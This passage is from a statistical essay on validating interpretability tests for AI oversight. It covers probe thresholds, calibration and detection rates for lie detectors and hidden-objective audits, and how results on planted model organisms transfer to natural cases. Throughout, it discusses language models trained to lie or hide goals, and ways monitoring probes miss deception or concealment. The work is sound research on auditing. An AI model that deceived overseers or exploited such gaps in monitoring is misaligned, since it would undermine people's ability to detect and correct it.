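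A random sample of the unflagged transcripts makes an estimate possible. If reviewers check 100 of the 950 and find 2 lies, the estimated number of missed lies is $950 \times 2/100 = 19$, and

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{40}{40 + 19} \approx 68\%.$$

Pooling the 150 checked transcripts without weighting them would give a very different answer. The probe flagged 40 of the 42 known lies, for an apparent sensitivity of 95 percent, and left 98 of the 108 known honest transcripts unflagged, for an apparent specificity of 91 percent. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represents 9.5 transcripts, while each flagged one represents only itself. Weighted accordingly, specificity is about 99 percent.

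The estimate of 68 percent is still imprecise because it depends on just two lies. The exact 95 percent interval for 2 out of 100 is 0.24 to 7.0 percent, which corresponds to between 2 and 67 missed lies, so sensitivity could be from about 37 to 95 percent. Reviewers could get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily among transcripts with scores just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common, and giving each one less weight to compensate. They would still need some transcripts with the lowest scores, because a lie that leaves no trace in the activations the probe uses could get any score.

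Reviewers' mistakes matter much more in this sample than among the flagged transcripts. If they wrongly see a lie in 2 percent of honest transcripts, they will find about 2 in a sample of 100 even if the probe missed no lies. The calculation would count these two errors as 19 missed lies and lower the estimated sensitivity from 100 to 68 percent. A second, independent review of every apparent miss would catch many of these errors. The reviewers should also re-read some transcripts they first judged honest, because correcting only the apparent misses would bias the sensitivity estimate upward.

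## Thresholds and what "calibrated" can mean

Correct labels let researchers count a test's errors, but the counts also depend on the threshold. Raising it lowers the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity together. Researchers often call a test "calibrated" once they have chosen a threshold with some care, but the word has three other common meanings, and each needs different evidence:

- An instrument is calibrated if someone has compared its readings with known standards, as a technician does by putting certified weights on a scale. For an interpretability test, the standards are known cases, both with and without the target condition.
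- A threshold is calibrated if researchers have set it to give a chosen false-alarm rate on a reference set. This takes many negatives but no positives.
- Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 90 percent of the transcripts given a 90 percent chance of containing a lie do contain one. Checking this takes many known cases at each level of probability.
- Wording is calibrated if its strength matches the strength of the evidence. Judging this takes the results themselves and a description of the cases behind them.

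A test can be calibrated in one sense but not in the others. For example, a threshold that flags exactly 1 percent of honest transcripts might catch no lies, and a probe that perfectly separates lies from honest answers might still give every lie a 0.2 probability of being a lie.

### Known standards

Known cases can show only that a test distinguishes those cases, and sometimes two different properties would distinguish them equally well. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a simple game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the bit from conversations with allies could instead be reading the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two differ only in conversations with rivals.

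Jayabahu compared two such probes on one version of the system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. One was retrained for that version, and the other was trained on a different version and kept fixed. Both were 100 percent accurate on new conversations with allies, so both would have passed a check that used only allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080, so the retrained probe ranked nearly all the cases backwards.

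A retrained probe therefore needs its own check, even if the training recipe hasn't changed. The known cases should also include some where only the target condition or only a likely substitute is present. When Jayabahu trained probes on allies and rivals together, the probes ranked every rival conversation correctly, though they also had about twice as many training examples.

### Setting a threshold step by step

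Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out a strict procedure for choosing a threshold, which in outline has five steps:

1. Decide what receives one verdict, and train the probe on data that will not be used again.
2. Score a reference set of negatives, with one score for each unit.
3. Sort the scores and choose the cut-off.
4. Freeze the probe, the cut-off and the rule for combining scores within a unit.
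5. Apply the frozen test once to separate data, and report the false alarms and detections there.

The last step is necessary because the rate on the reference set is true by construction. If researchers put the cut-off at the eleventh-highest of 1,000 scores and flag anything above it, they will flag 10 of the 1,000, whatever the probe measures. The rate on new cases of the same kind will be somewhat different. With $n$ independent reference cases and the cut-off at the $r$-th highest score, the true false-alarm rate $q$ follows a beta distribution if there are no tied scores:

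$$q \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; n-r+1), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{r}{n+1}.$$

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that this randomness comes entirely from the sample of controls. If a cut-off flags 10 of 1,000 controls, the true rate at which it flags controls will be between 0.55 and 1.8 percent in 95 percent of such studies. If it flags 1 of 100, the range is 0.2 to 5.5 percent, so calling it "a 1 percent threshold" overstates how precisely the rate is known.

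The invented example has the same problem if the researchers chose its threshold by looking at the 20 controls. A threshold set at the second-highest control score flags 1 of the 20, or 5 percent, but the expected proportion of new controls flagged is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. The specificity of 0.95 is an unbiased estimate only if the researchers fixed the threshold before anyone scored those controls.

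Gao chooses the cut-off more cautiously, taking the lowest one whose 95 percent upper limit on $q$ is within the allowed rate. With 100 reference cases and an allowed rate of 10 percent, this is the fifth-highest score, which has an upper limit of 8.9 percent. If there are too few cases for any cut-off to qualify, the procedure doesn't set one. This happened in one of Gao's four studies, which had only 23 reference cases. Without a cut-off, the test raised no alarms, and Gao doesn't count that as a false-alarm rate of zero.

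The guarantee also requires the new cases to resemble the reference cases. Gao tested a probe on an AI agent that had just read a tool's output containing an attacker's instructions (a prompt injection). The probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and Gao set the threshold using the highest score among the safe attempts. At the setting meant to keep false alarms below 10 percent, 14 of 75 test cases (18.7 percent) produced one. If the test cases had been like the reference cases, this many false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2 percent of the time. Both sets came from the same benchmark, but they must have differed in some way that affected the scores.

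### A threshold set on the wrong quantity

A mistake in the second or third step can change a headline result without affecting the probe. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe that several later studies have built on. They reported that it detected at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method.

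The probe scores every token, and the score for a response is the mean over its tokens. To flag 1 percent of ordinary responses, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of their mean scores. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and took the 99th percentile of the single-token scores. Setting the threshold on response means lowered the detection rate on a dataset of role-played deception from 96 to 73.2 percent.

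The corrected test caught fewer deceptive responses, so its threshold must have been higher. This is a little surprising. Means usually vary less than single-token scores, so one might expect their 99th percentile to be lower and the corrected test to flag more. Cooney and colleagues don't explain the result, but short responses are one possible reason. Suppose that 98 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each and two have only 5 tokens, all with unusually high scores. Those 10 tokens are 0.05 percent of the pooled tokens, so they hardly affect a percentile over tokens. But the two responses are 2 percent of all responses, and a threshold taken from the pooled tokens could flag both.

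The lower threshold must also have flagged more than 1 percent of the ordinary responses, so the published detection rate corresponded to a higher false-alarm rate than the one stated. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, because the AUROC doesn't use a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that their thresholds were unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could change the detection rate a lot.

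### One percent of what?

Even a correctly calculated false-positive rate of 1 percent applies only to the kind of text in the reference set. Suppose the reference set is ordinary chat, its scores follow a normal curve, and the threshold flags the top 1 percent. If harmless messages of another kind score one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, the same threshold will flag 9 percent of them. If they score two standard deviations higher, it will flag 37 percent.

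Real probes show differences of this size. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four language models to detect harmful requests. The 450 training prompts included harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" At their default threshold, the probes flagged 0 to 3 percent of everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They flagged 29 to 42 percent of the prompts in another dataset, where the prompts sound harmful but the makers' moderation process had judged them safe. Some of those labels may be wrong, but probably not enough of them to explain a gap this large.

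Detection rates changed just as much. Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in the training collection, but it caught only 19 to 34 percent of toxic prompts from the other collection.

Alpaca is a common reference set, and Cooney and colleagues used answers to its instructions to set the thresholds for their lie detectors. Everyday instructions are convenient because almost none of the answers involve deception, but those answers are also easy negatives. A developer who monitors fiction, negotiations or security work will see harmless text that looks much more like the target condition, and a false positive rate measured on Alpaca gives little idea of how often the test would flag such text.

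A change in the probe's training data can matter as much as a change in the reference set. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the false-alarm rates of lie detectors that catch 90 percent of lies. When the detectors were trained on the same kind of conversation they were tested on, the false-alarm rate was below 3 percent for all models with more than a billion parameters. When detectors for the Qwen models were trained on a different dataset, the rate exceeded 30 percent.

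Google DeepMind built probes to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose the threshold on one kind of data and tested it on others, including long conversations absent from both the training and validation data. They also defined a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless text: unrelated requests, short requests that resemble attacks, conversations with several turns, and long inputs. This format is probably the most useful for readers, because they can look for the kind of text closest to their own.

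### How a ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on two kinds of lying. In the first, instructions told the models to lie about trivia that they knew. On these prompted lies, the detectors generally did better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The second kind came from their 13 trained model organisms, whose beliefs they had tried to verify. Apart from a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, every detector did much worse on those. The table gives the medians:

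| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The second probe reads the activations when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector classifies the model by how strongly it leans towards "yes" on each of 50 yes/no questions unrelated to the possible lie, and doesn't use activations.

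On trained lying, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but its AUROC is well above 0.5. The simplest way this can happen is for all the scores to shift by the same amount. Suppose that honest answers score between 1 and 4, lies score between 6 and 9, and the threshold is 5. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, lies will score between 1 and 4. They will still score higher than every honest answer, so the AUROC will still be 1, but the test will no longer flag anything and its balanced accuracy will be 0.50. Raising every score by 5 would also give 0.50, because the test would flag everything.

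The probe's ranking did get worse as well, from 0.91 to 0.75, and a rough calculation can separate the two effects. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow normal curves with the same spread, the AUROC determines the distance between the curves in standard deviations, and that distance determines the best possible balanced accuracy:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}), \qquad \text{best balanced accuracy} = \Phi(d'/2),$$

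where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.91 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.83, and 0.75 allows about 0.68. On these assumptions, the weaker ranking accounts for a fall to about 0.68, and the position of the threshold accounts for the rest of the fall to 0.52. (The assumptions are clearly not exact, since the probe's actual balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.85.)

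A strict threshold can produce a low balanced accuracy even if the scores haven't shifted. At an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that flagged exactly 1 percent of the organisms' honest answers would catch only 8 or 9 percent of their lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Scores that have shifted relative to the threshold can give nearly the same balanced accuracy, so readers need the sensitivity and specificity separately to tell the two cases apart.

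Choosing a new threshold using labelled answers from the organisms might bring the balanced accuracy back to around 0.68. But the probe would then flag about a third of honest answers, which is too many for almost any monitoring system.

Cooney and colleagues also tested whether training caused the decline by prompting an ordinary model with the instructions behind their Gender Secret model organisms, which deny knowing the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy was again at chance (0.50), and its AUROC was 0.68. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90. The Goldowsky-Dill probe therefore seems to have trouble with this style of lying whether it is trained or prompted, while fine-tuning seems to have weakened the "Did you lie?" probe.

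Moving the threshold doesn't help when a probe fails to rank lies above honest answers. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B with the default Goldowsky-Dill recipe and tested it on ten deception datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374 on another, where the probe tended to score honest answers higher than lies. Probes trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the second dataset, but the researchers chose those instructions by their results on the test data.

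A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful detection at a strict threshold, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. One of Gao's probes for prompt injection had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5 percent setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once. In another of Gao's studies, a change in training lowered the AUROC of a probe that predicted refusals from 0.93 to 0.92, but at the 10 percent setting the probe caught 81 percent of refusals instead of 78, with fewer false alarms. Gao tried this change after seeing the test results, and a similar change for the 5 percent setting made detection worse, so the result shows only that AUROC and detection at a given threshold can move in opposite directions.

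### When a score is meant as a probability

Many probes produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. To check whether it behaves like one, researchers group known cases by score and calculate how often the condition is present in each group. A reliability diagram plots that frequency against the score. If the probe is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, and if it is overconfident, the frequencies are less extreme than the scores. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

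The Brier score measures the error of each probability directly. For $N$ cases with stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, which are 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent, the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. It rewards calibration and discrimination together. If half of the transcripts contain lies, a probe that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its Brier score is 0.25. A probe that gives half of the transcripts 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and is right about 90 percent of them, scores 0.09. If it gave 0.99 and 0.01 and made the same mistakes, it would score only slightly worse, 0.098, although its stated chance of error would be ten times too low. A paper that reports a Brier score should therefore show the reliability diagram too.

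Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured calibration for probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They trained the probes on questions in textbook prose and tested them on other questions, each written in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinical note and casual chat. The probes still ranked answers fairly well, with the AUROC falling by about 0.10 on average. But for one model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, and the expected calibration error averaged 0.341 across models and styles.

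Such scores can often be corrected with labelled data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that converts each score into a probability without changing the order of the cases, and it reduced the average error to 0.135. Mishra and colleagues use a conventional limit of 0.05 for good calibration, and nearly all of their results exceeded it. However, each final test set seems to have had only about 100 answers. If 100 answers were spread evenly over ten groups, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an expected calibration error of about 0.10 by chance. The test was therefore too small to show whether the corrected scores were well calibrated, though the raw scores clearly were not.

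Audits of whole models have far fewer cases than this. Suppose that an auditor gives ten verdicts, each with a stated confidence of 97 percent, and all ten turn out to be correct. The result is more likely if the auditor's verdicts really are 97 percent reliable than if they are 90 percent reliable, but only by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.97}{0.90}\right)^{10} \approx 2.1.$$

An auditor who is 97 percent reliable makes about one error in every 33 verdicts, and one who is 90 percent reliable makes one in every 10, but ten correct verdicts barely distinguish them. Favouring 97 percent over 90 by a factor of 20 would require 40 correct verdicts in a row, and an auditor who really was 97 percent reliable would make at least one mistake in 40 verdicts about 70 percent of the time. With 97 correct verdicts out of 100, the exact 95 percent interval for reliability runs from 91.5 to 99.4 percent,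 which just excludes 90. In the saboteur exercise described earlier, the human auditor gave a probability above 97 percent for three models and was right each time. Those three verdicts are almost no evidence for 97 percent reliability over 90, since they favour it by a factor of only 1.25.

Calibration also depends on how common the condition is among the cases. If half of the transcripts in the test set contain lies, a score that corresponds to a 90 percent chance of a lie there would correspond to only about an 8 percent chance in a set where one in a hundred transcripts contains a lie, even if the probe works equally well on both sets.

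### The strongest use that each kind of evidence allows

Gao sets the rule for wording claims in advance. A program checks the frozen results against three possible claims and assigns the strongest one they support. The weakest is that a probe can read some relevant information from the activations, which requires the probe to rank new examples well. The next is that the probe outperforms a stated competitor that uses only the text. The strongest is that the test is valid as an alarm, which requires an independently set threshold, enough positive cases, and acceptable error rates on separate data. Two of Gao's four studies supported the middle claim, two supported only the weakest, and none supported the strongest, even though most of the AUROCs were high.

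Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction for lie detectors. They think current detectors can plausibly contribute to a wider audit, where even a moderate signal is useful, but that current methods cannot support a statement such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95 percent".

For each kind of evidence, the table gives the strongest statement containing the word "calibrated" that a report could defend:

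| Evidence | Strongest defensible statement |
|---|---|
| Correct readings on known positives and negatives | "Calibrated against these known cases", with their kind and number |
| A threshold chosen on reference negatives, with no separate test | "Threshold calibrated to flag 1 percent of this reference set" |
| The same threshold, frozen and applied to separate negatives | "Calibrated for a 1 percent false-alarm rate on this kind of text", with the measured rate and its interval |
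| Many known outcomes at each level of stated probability | "Calibrated probabilities for cases of this kind, at this base rate" |
| Ten correct verdicts at 97 percent confidence | None about probabilities; report "10 of 10 correct" |

A report can claim calibration only if readers can compare each conclusion with the counts behind it. In the invented example, the researchers could say that they calibrated the test against 20 planted models and 20 controls. If they chose the threshold on those same controls, they should say so, and they could not report 5 percent as the test's measured false-alarm rate. Either way, they have no basis for giving a calibrated probability that the verdict on the next model is correct.

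## Whether detection rates measured on planted cases hold for natural ones

The next model a developer tests is unlikely to resemble the 20 planted ones. If it has a hidden objective, that objective probably arose as a side effect of ordinary training, and nobody checked that it was strong enough to study. The sensitivity estimate of 0.85 could be far too high for models like that.

### Spectrum effects

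Medical researchers have a similar problem. They call the range of patients in a study its spectrum, and a test can look excellent on one spectrum and poor on another. Suppose a blood marker for bowel cancer rises with tumour size. In arbitrary units, it averages 0 in healthy volunteers, 1 in people with an inflamed bowel but no cancer, 1.5 in patients with early cancer, and 4 in patients with advanced cancer. Results in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and doctors flag any result above 2.

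| Groups in the study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer and healthy volunteers | 98% | 98% | 43 |
| Early cancer and inflamed bowels | 31% | 84% | 1.9 |

Both rows use the same marker and threshold, but the patients doctors are unsure about, and order the test for, are mostly in the second row. When the detection rate depends on the mix of patients like this, it is called a spectrum effect.

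Many interpretability studies are closer to the first row. Planted models are like severe cases, because researchers train them heavily on a single behaviour and may discard those that show it weakly. Untouched models are like healthy volunteers. The equivalent of the doubtful patients is models with a weak or rare tendency that nobody intended, and models with unusual but harmless training.

The training used to plant a case can also leave traces that a natural case wouldn't have, and a test may respond to those instead. A test for an infection would have the same problem if it were validated on volunteers infected by injection and responded to the needle marks. Comparison with matched models would expose a test that detects only fine-tuning, but it might not expose one that identifies the subject of the fine-tuning from its traces, because the traces in matched models would point to a different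 subject.

### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such traces are easy to read. They ran fine-tuned models and the corresponding originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer,

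$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}},$$

and averaged it over the samples. They then translated the average difference into words from the model's vocabulary, and also used it to steer the model while it answered everyday prompts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". When they asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model recommended high-growth stocks.

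To turn this into a test, they gave an AI agent the words and the steered answers and asked it to describe what the fine-tuning was about. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally required only the broad subject and a 4 required specific details. The study covered 33 planted models built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
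|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The advantage over chatting is large, but the 91 percent is how often the agent named the subject of a fine-tuning run that it knew had taken place. The 33 models are also far from independent, since 20 of them share five sets of false facts.

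Minder and colleagues present the result mainly as a warning about planted models. They suspect overfitting, because if every training example concerns cakes, a model can do better on those examples by representing cakes all the time. To check this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training, however, left little or no readable trace. The agent's high success rate may therefore depend on a kind of training that doesn't produce natural behaviours.

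Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. Adding only 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 about the false facts weakened the traces significantly. With 40,000 unrelated documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. However, one of the three models also learned the false facts less well when unrelated text was mixed in, so some of the drop in detection may be due to a weaker behaviour.

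### The same behaviour from different training

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the behaviour's strength, researchers need models that show the same behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) built 54 such models from two small base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They used three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military matters.

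Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model. They use transcripts, synthetic documents, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the quirk, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh introduces the quirk during the model's original post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Szablewski and colleagues reran one part of that stage on about 378,000 examples, of which they had modified or added less than 2.5 percent. This is closer to how a natural behaviour might arise, although those examples are still designed to show the quirk.

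They adjusted the length and learning rate of each training run until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates on relevant prompts, usually within five percentage points. For the OLMo models with the original post-training method, the rates were 31 percent for cakes, 12 percent for food and 81 percent for submarines. They also checked that an investigator who saw only ordinary outputs could rarely guess the quirk, and excluded two submarine models that failed this check.

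They then applied four interpretability methods, mostly to the difference between a model and an earlier version of it. For activation oracles and steering, an investigator who did not know the quirk had to guess it. For the logit lens, which translates activations into vocabulary words, a judge who knew the quirk scored how much probability fell on related words. For SAEs, a judge who also knew the quirk counted related features. The logit lens and SAE results therefore measure how strong a trace is, but don't show whether an auditor who didn't know the quirk would have found it.

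Leaving out SAEs and any scores too low to distinguish from noise, the most detectable version of a quirk scored between 1.2 and 20.4 times as high as the least detectable. The logit lens produced the widest gap, on the OLMo submarine models:

| Training method | Responses showing the quirk | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Part of original post-training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
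| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The model that showed the quirk most often had the weakest trace. For the food quirk, the order was almost reversed. Original post-training had the highest logit-lens score (0.024) and unmixed transcripts had one of the lowest (0.0009), although scores this small may be mostly noise. With activation oracles and steering, original post-training gave the lowest or second-lowest detection for nearly every quirk, while the order of the other methods varied by quirk.

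Changing the base model also changed the order substantially in two of four comparisons between OLMo and Gemma, while the other two gave similar orders. The submarine quirk was harder to detect with every method tried when a language model wrote the training examples from scratch than when they came from an existing dataset. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the gaps are probably not due to chance, but the researchers tested shuffling only on the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

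SAEs were nearly useless on prompts unrelated to the quirk, where only one of twelve models scored above the noise level (0.062 against 0.057). Activation oracles had much less noise. When the researchers applied the judge for one quirk to models with a different quirk, the upper limit on its rate of false matches was at most 6.4 percent.

A revised version of the study adds models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of another model with a different architecture. Detection averaged 16.3 percent on these models, compared with 41.1 percent on directly trained models, even though the researchers again matched how often the two groups showed the quirk. But models that imitated a teacher with the quirk in its prompt were easier to detect, although some also revealed the quirk in their ordinary outputs.

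The two studies' results on mixing differ. In the first version of their paper, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in four comparisons and raised it in two. In the revision, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. The studies may differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant and Minder and colleagues did not. That can't be the full explanation, because two of Minder and colleagues' three models kept most of their false beliefs and still lost most of their traces. The amount of training also differed greatly. Outside the original post-training, the OLMo food and submarine models were trained on only 80 to 2,816 examples each, compared with at least 40,000 in the earlier mixing experiments. For now, researchers shouldn't assume that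 a mixed model is a harder test than an unmixed one.

AuditBench found that detection rates varied widely across training methods, but it didn't match how strongly the models showed their quirks. The new study makes it much harder to attribute such variation to strength alone. However, it covers only small models with harmless quirks and changes only one stage of post-training. The study predicts that quirks from earlier stages will be harder to find, which seems plausible but is untested.

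### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied natural rather than planted cases in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They sampled 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had a language model flag unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited each prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

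These experiments provide labels without anyone having to know what is inside the model. The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each claim was true, once from the transcript alone and once with up to five queries as well to a tool that reads the target's activations.

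None of the tools helped on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.812 with an SAE, 0.810 with an activation oracle and 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder. Varying the number of queries and tokens per query changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every interval included zero. The tools also didn't help on a second target, Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the autoencoder.

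The predictor did use the tools' output. With the autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. It predicted an effect less often, as it would with a higher decision threshold. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 3 of 479 true claims.

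Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect because an auditor can search the activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a model's secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is often in the prompt itself, like the names "max" and "min", so the activations contain no such unexpected concept.

This is good evidence that success on planted models doesn't guarantee help with natural behaviour, but it doesn't give a detection rate for natural hidden objectives. The behaviours were already visible in the transcripts, and the question was what caused them, so the study changed both the origin of the behaviour and the task. A useful next step would be to test whether the same tools can predict the effects of prompt edits on planted models. If they failed there too, the task would be the likelier explanation for the failure.

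The selection of cases also matters. The researchers kept behaviours that occurred at least 30 percent of the time and had a concrete cause that a prompt edit could isolate. They excluded tools that intervene on activations, because using these could come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. Anyone with access to the model could run the edit, so the task is only a stand-in for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was in a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones. That seems right for questions about causes, but it is less clear for a test that only has to detect that something is present.

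### Reporting how well a test transfers

A report can't give a detection rate for natural cases without any to test, but it can show how much the rate varies among planted ones. Suppose the researchers in the invented example expand their study to 120 planted models, each with a different objective, with 20 made by each of six training methods. They first choose the test's layer and threshold using models from all six methods. They then repeat the choice six times, each time leaving out the models made by a different method and testing on those.

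| Training method | Flagged, method included in tuning | Flagged, method left out of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 20/20 | 19/20 |
| Transcripts | 20/20 | 19/20 |
| Preference pairs | 19/20 | 18/20 |
| Imitation of another model | 19/20 | 18/20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19/20 | 17/20 |
| Part of original post-training | 17/20 | 11/20 |
| Total | 114/120 (95%) | 102/120 (85%) |

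The right-hand column gives the better estimate of how the test will perform on a new model, because nobody will have tuned the test on the process that produced that model's objective. Each repetition sets its own threshold, so the report should also give the false-alarm rate for each repetition.

The report should list the worst stratum separately. Here its detection rate is 11 out of 20, or 55 percent, with an exact interval from 32 to 77 percent. Picking the lowest of six results makes the rate look somewhat worse than it is. But if the true rate were 85 percent for every method, the lowest count would typically be about 15, and it would be 11 or lower in less than 1 percent of studies, so the weakness is probably real.

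An exact interval for 102 out of 120 runs from about 77 to 91 percent, but it treats all the models as interchangeable. To allow for differences between methods, the researchers can convert each method's detection rate $p_i$ to log odds, $\ell_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. For the right-hand column, these have a mean $\bar{\ell}$ of 2.04 and a standard deviation $s$ of 1.02. With $k = 6$ methods and a $t$ value of 2.57, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average method and the 95 percent prediction interval for one new method are

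$$\bar{\ell} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{\ell} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}.$$

Converted back to percentages, the confidence interval runs from 73 to 96 percent and the prediction interval from 31 to 99 percent. Adding more methods to these six would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval would stay wide because a new method can differ from the average even when researchers know the average precisely.

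The prediction interval covers the rate that they would observe in 20 models made with the seventh method, so it includes the luck of a small sample. A rough correction for this gives about 50 to 98 percent for the method's true rate. (The log odds are infinite when a test flags every model in a stratum, so researchers often add half a detection and half a miss to each count.)

The calculation uses only six methods and assumes that their log odds follow a normal distribution. A simpler check doesn't need that assumption. If the seventh method is no more unusual than the other six, there is a one in seven chance, or about 14 percent, that its detection rate will fall below the lowest observed so far. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take results from 19 training methods instead of six.

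Both calculations treat the next case as another draw from the same collection of methods, but a natural objective doesn't come from that collection. If detection falls as training becomes more realistic, the rate for the most realistic stratum is a better estimate for natural cases than the average, though even that may be too high. Deliberate concealment by a model can lower detection further. The report should therefore say that the prediction interval applies only to new planted cases, and state which kinds of training, behaviour and base model it covers. It should also state how often the models in each stratum showed the behaviour, so that readers can tell whether low detection reflects the training method or a behaviour that rarely appears.

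### Whether planted cases can still rank tools

Even if detection rates on planted models don't hold for natural ones, planted models could still help in choosing between tools. A tool that finds more planted objectives might also find more natural ones, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high can still show which of two rooms is warmer.

This works only if the tools keep the same ranking when the cases change. The ranking changed between groups of models in AuditBench, and the ranking of lie detectors changed between prompted and trained lies. Szablewski and colleagues found that different training methods were hard for different tools, so the gap between two tools can depend on the training method. Their four interpretability scores are on different scales, so their results don't directly show a change in ranking.

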